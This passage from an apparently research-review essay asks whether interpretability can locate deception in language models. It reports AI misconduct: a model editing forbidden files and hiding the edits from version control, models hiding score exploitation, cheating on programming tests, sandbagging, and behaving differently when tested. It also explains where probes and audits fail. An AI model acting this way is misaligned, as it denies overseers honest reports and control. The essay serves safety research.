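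These objections to the tests would apply even if deception had a neat location. Smith and colleagues also doubt that it must have one. They expect simpler kinds of deception to use separate, special-purpose mechanisms. Strategic deception might have no common mechanism, much as a chess program can repeat a type of attack because its search keeps finding it, without having a component for that attack. This is a milder form of Soares's argument, since they treat the matter as an open empirical question.

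In an essay earlier that year, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda went further and argued that current methods leave so much of a model unexplained that failing to find deception can't establish that there is none. Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one safeguard among several, because behavioural tests can miss deception too, and the probes' record supports this modest role.

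### Concealment in a frontier model

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, provides the evidence that is hardest to dismiss as role-play, and includes an analysis of the model's internal activity. According to kenhuangus in *Agentic AI*, early versions of the model sometimes took actions they appeared to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide them. This happened in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. In one case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then altered the version-control system so that the edits wouldn't appear in the history.

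Features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes. According to Failure First's analysis of the card, such features could be active even when the model's written reasoning gave no clear sign of them. Smith and colleagues worried about this kind of unspoken deception.

The function of these features is less clear. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, when Anthropic steered features for "transgressive" actions, moderate steering made the model more likely to carry out the action, while strong steering made it refuse. Because the effect reversed, the features seem to represent the fact that an action is forbidden rather than simply trigger the action. A model can use that information either to hide the action or to decide against it.

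The goals in these cases were ordinary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes the model as taking reckless and deceptive actions while pursuing objectives users had given it. This fits the no-part hypothesis fairly well, since it suggests the model was using its general abilities in situations where hiding something helped it finish the task, though a handful of episodes can't rule out a switch for deception.

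Anthropic had already used several interpretability methods as practical tools in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Outside such cards, nearly all the experiments use open models much weaker than the best ones, and researchers induce the deception with an instruction, a threat, a role or a payoff. Researchers also start from deception they already know about and look for what accompanies or weakens it. None of these experiments removes a candidate part and then searches hard for any other way the model might deceive, with new incentives, further training and enough time to write notes, as ruling deception out would require.

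## How far other safety-relevant behaviours have been located

Researchers have tried to locate several other safety-relevant behaviours in models, often with the tools they use on deception. Their results help show whether deception is unusually hard to locate.

### Refusing harmful requests

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues tied the refusal of harmful requests to a single direction in a model's activations. Later work, which *Minionese* (2026) summarizes, complicated this account. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusal involves several directions, spanning up to five dimensions, in every model it tested.

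Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. Each set gave a different refusal direction. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But many kinds of refusal shared a core of features, and the remaining features were specific to particular kinds.

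Models also seem to represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. *HARC* (2026) found in five model families that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in some layers. The distinction matters when someone tells a model about suicidal thoughts, the situation that *Risk and Refusal* (2026) studies, because the model should recognize the danger without refusing to talk. Pandey's shared heads suggest that deception may also divide into noticing a falsehood and deciding whether to state it.

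### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Emergent misalignment is the name for this effect, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model broadly harmful. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

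To find what changes inside the model, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 2.1 million features. They then took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

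The most effective feature, named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it made the misaligned copies behave better. The change in its activity separated all the misaligned copies from all the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm. The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it.

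These features have different effects, however. Steering with "toxic persona" increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that most of the features that changed greatly in its models didn't appear to concern alignment, but features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger in every model.

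In another 2025 study, Soligo and colleagues directly tested whether a direction found in one model also works in models trained differently. They computed the direction as the average difference in one model's activity between misaligned and aligned answers. Removing it made many other misaligned models more aligned, according to Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether emergently misaligned models also share components. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on a different kind of bad advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the model towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. With random rankings, the chance of even one such head would be less than one in a thousand.

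They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with what the same heads produce in the original model:

| Share of answers that were misaligned | Medical advice | Financial advice | Extreme sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heads replaced | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Random heads from the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |

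This is good evidence that the heads matter, although it comes from only nine prompts and one original model. It doesn't show that fine-tuning stored the misalignment in those heads. The replacement outputs came from the original model running on the same text, so they also lacked any changes that fine-tuning made in earlier layers. The heads may just pass those changes on, like the heads that Sun and colleagues found by copying activity instead of weights.

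Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a candidate for the part of a model behind emergent misalignment before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters the same answers twice, first describing the speaker as reckless and then as careful, and extracted a small subspace from the difference in activations. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

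But with the subspace removed, the model didn't learn the narrow bad behaviour either, so the method may have prevented broad misalignment only by stopping the model from learning what it was trained to do. Editing the weights after training didn't work. After one such edit, about 97% of the signal re-formed in the subspace that Nadaf had cleared.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) connects this case to deception. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data made 40.7% of its answers misaligned. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty direction from the original model raised its score on the MASK honesty benchmark above the original model's, but only reduced the share of misaligned answers to between 20% and 25%.

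### Hidden objectives

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to hide this. Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Some teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data. Internal methods therefore helped, but a contest like this can't show how much, because the same people can't repeat it once they know the answer.

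Sheshadri and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by having an AI agent do the investigating. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to one country's interests, across 56 models and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised success to 58.0% by using a second model to write many openings for the target model to continue, without using the target's internals. Internal tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they slightly lowered the agent's success. Steering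 models towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have.

A tool can also find a relevant feature without revealing what the model does with it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder identified features for the format of programming problems, but the investigating agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

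### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Developers usually look for signs of this recognition in the model's written reasoning, which may be misleading. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction whether they had been tested, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

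Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish tests from real use, and the best one reached an AUROC of 0.829. They also told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, and tried to reverse the effect by steering.

- Steering with the probes' directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy.
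- Steering with features recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost as much.
- A note about deployment in the prompt recovered 83%.

The model was underperforming because of an instruction, though, so changing its awareness of being tested needn't have helped.

A probe may also respond to the format of a test. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on the usual data, benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests. When Devbunova rewrote chat requests in the format of a benchmark, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Training on both formats in both contexts reduced this to 7.2%. Even that probe might have learned to recognize the four datasets, since the prompts used to train and evaluate it came from the same sources.

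The direction found for a behaviour can also depend on the wording used to find it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that two directions for test awareness agreed much less when they came from different wordings of the idea than from the same wording with different test items. Researchers build directions for refusal and truthfulness in the same way, so those may have the same problem.

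Different measures of test awareness also often disagree. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how well up to 37 open models detected tests, how much their behaviour changed and how easily steering affected them. Only one of 15 correlations between the measures was significant. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that probe scores barely predicted whether a model would say it was being tested, although steering along the probe's direction made models say so more often.

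Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, created a better standard for checking these tools. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, but not to mention tests in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to one set of multiple-choice questions. It appeared in 5.0% of answers to a set of harmful requests, but in 94.3% when the prompt said that this was a test. So without that statement, the symbol mostly indicates that the model has noticed exam-style questions.

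Three kinds of internal tool were used to predict the symbol before the model wrote it. The best version of each had a median AUROC of between 0.63 and 0.72 across four datasets, but on one dataset none did clearly better than guessing. On real user conversations, steering towards "test" along one direction raised the share of answers with the symbol from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.9%. But reading the same direction just before the model began to reason predicted the symbol no better than guessing, so in Craver's terms stimulation succeeded but detection failed. The direction can influence what the model concludes, but the model may normally reach its conclusion in some other way.

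### Late training and general ability

Emergent misalignment, which comes from a short, late stage of training, is the best located of these behaviours. Awareness of being tested draws on a general ability to work out what is going on, and its location is much less clear. This difference fits the idea that late training adds something small and separate to the network.

However, the behaviours in *AuditBench* also came from short, late training, and internal tools often failed to reveal them. Unlike the researchers who studied emergent misalignment, the *AuditBench* agent didn't know what behaviour to look for and had no tool that compared the model with its original. When Minder and colleagues gave an agent the differences in a model's activity before and after fine-tuning, it identified the subject of the training significantly better than agents that could only prompt the model. A recent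 change may therefore be easy to find, provided that someone has kept the earlier model.

Finding what changed in training also doesn't show where the underlying ability is. GPT-4o could presumably write like a villain before it was trained on bad advice, and Nadaf's subspace also existed before the bad training. These studies seem to have found something that switches on an existing ability, rather than a part of the network dedicated to the behaviour.

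Late training can also make the direction for a general ability more stable. Heidari and colleagues studied two Olmo models using published checkpoints from several stages of training. The base models already distinguished tests from real conversations. The first stage of fine-tuning changed the direction (cosine similarity with the original was 0.72 or 0.83), and later stages barely changed it. Steering along the direction had a larger effect after each stage. So a behaviour can depend on a general ability and still become easier to control through one direction.

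### Planted and unplanned behaviours

Findings about planted behaviours may not generalize. In *AuditBench*, the same 14 behaviours were much easier to find after some kinds of training than after others, with average success across tools ranging from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on the kind of training. Sheshadri and colleagues also suspect that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable set of representations, which would make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely.

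Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 19 small models with harmless planted quirks. The logit lens, which converts activations partway through a model into words, revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool could therefore fail because the training that planted the quirk damaged the model. Since planting can bias results in either direction, researchers can't correct for it by discounting every success by a fixed amount.

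Emergent misalignment is fairer evidence about unplanned behaviour, because the researchers trained only the narrow behaviour and the broader misalignment followed. In an experiment that comes closer still to unplanned deception, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tests. The model gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it became more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools it didn't have. Steering the original GPT-4o with a feature for characters who lie or deceive also increased this behaviour. But the researchers found the feature by looking at prompts that elicited the misbehaviour, after brief fine-tuning.

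So far, deception looks more like awareness of being tested than like emergent misalignment. Probes for deception are also sensitive to wording and transfer unreliably. If a late stage of training made a model generally dishonest, comparing it with an earlier version might reveal a switch. But a model that deceives only when it benefits from doing so may have no honest earlier version to compare it with, because the earlier version might also have deceived in that situation.
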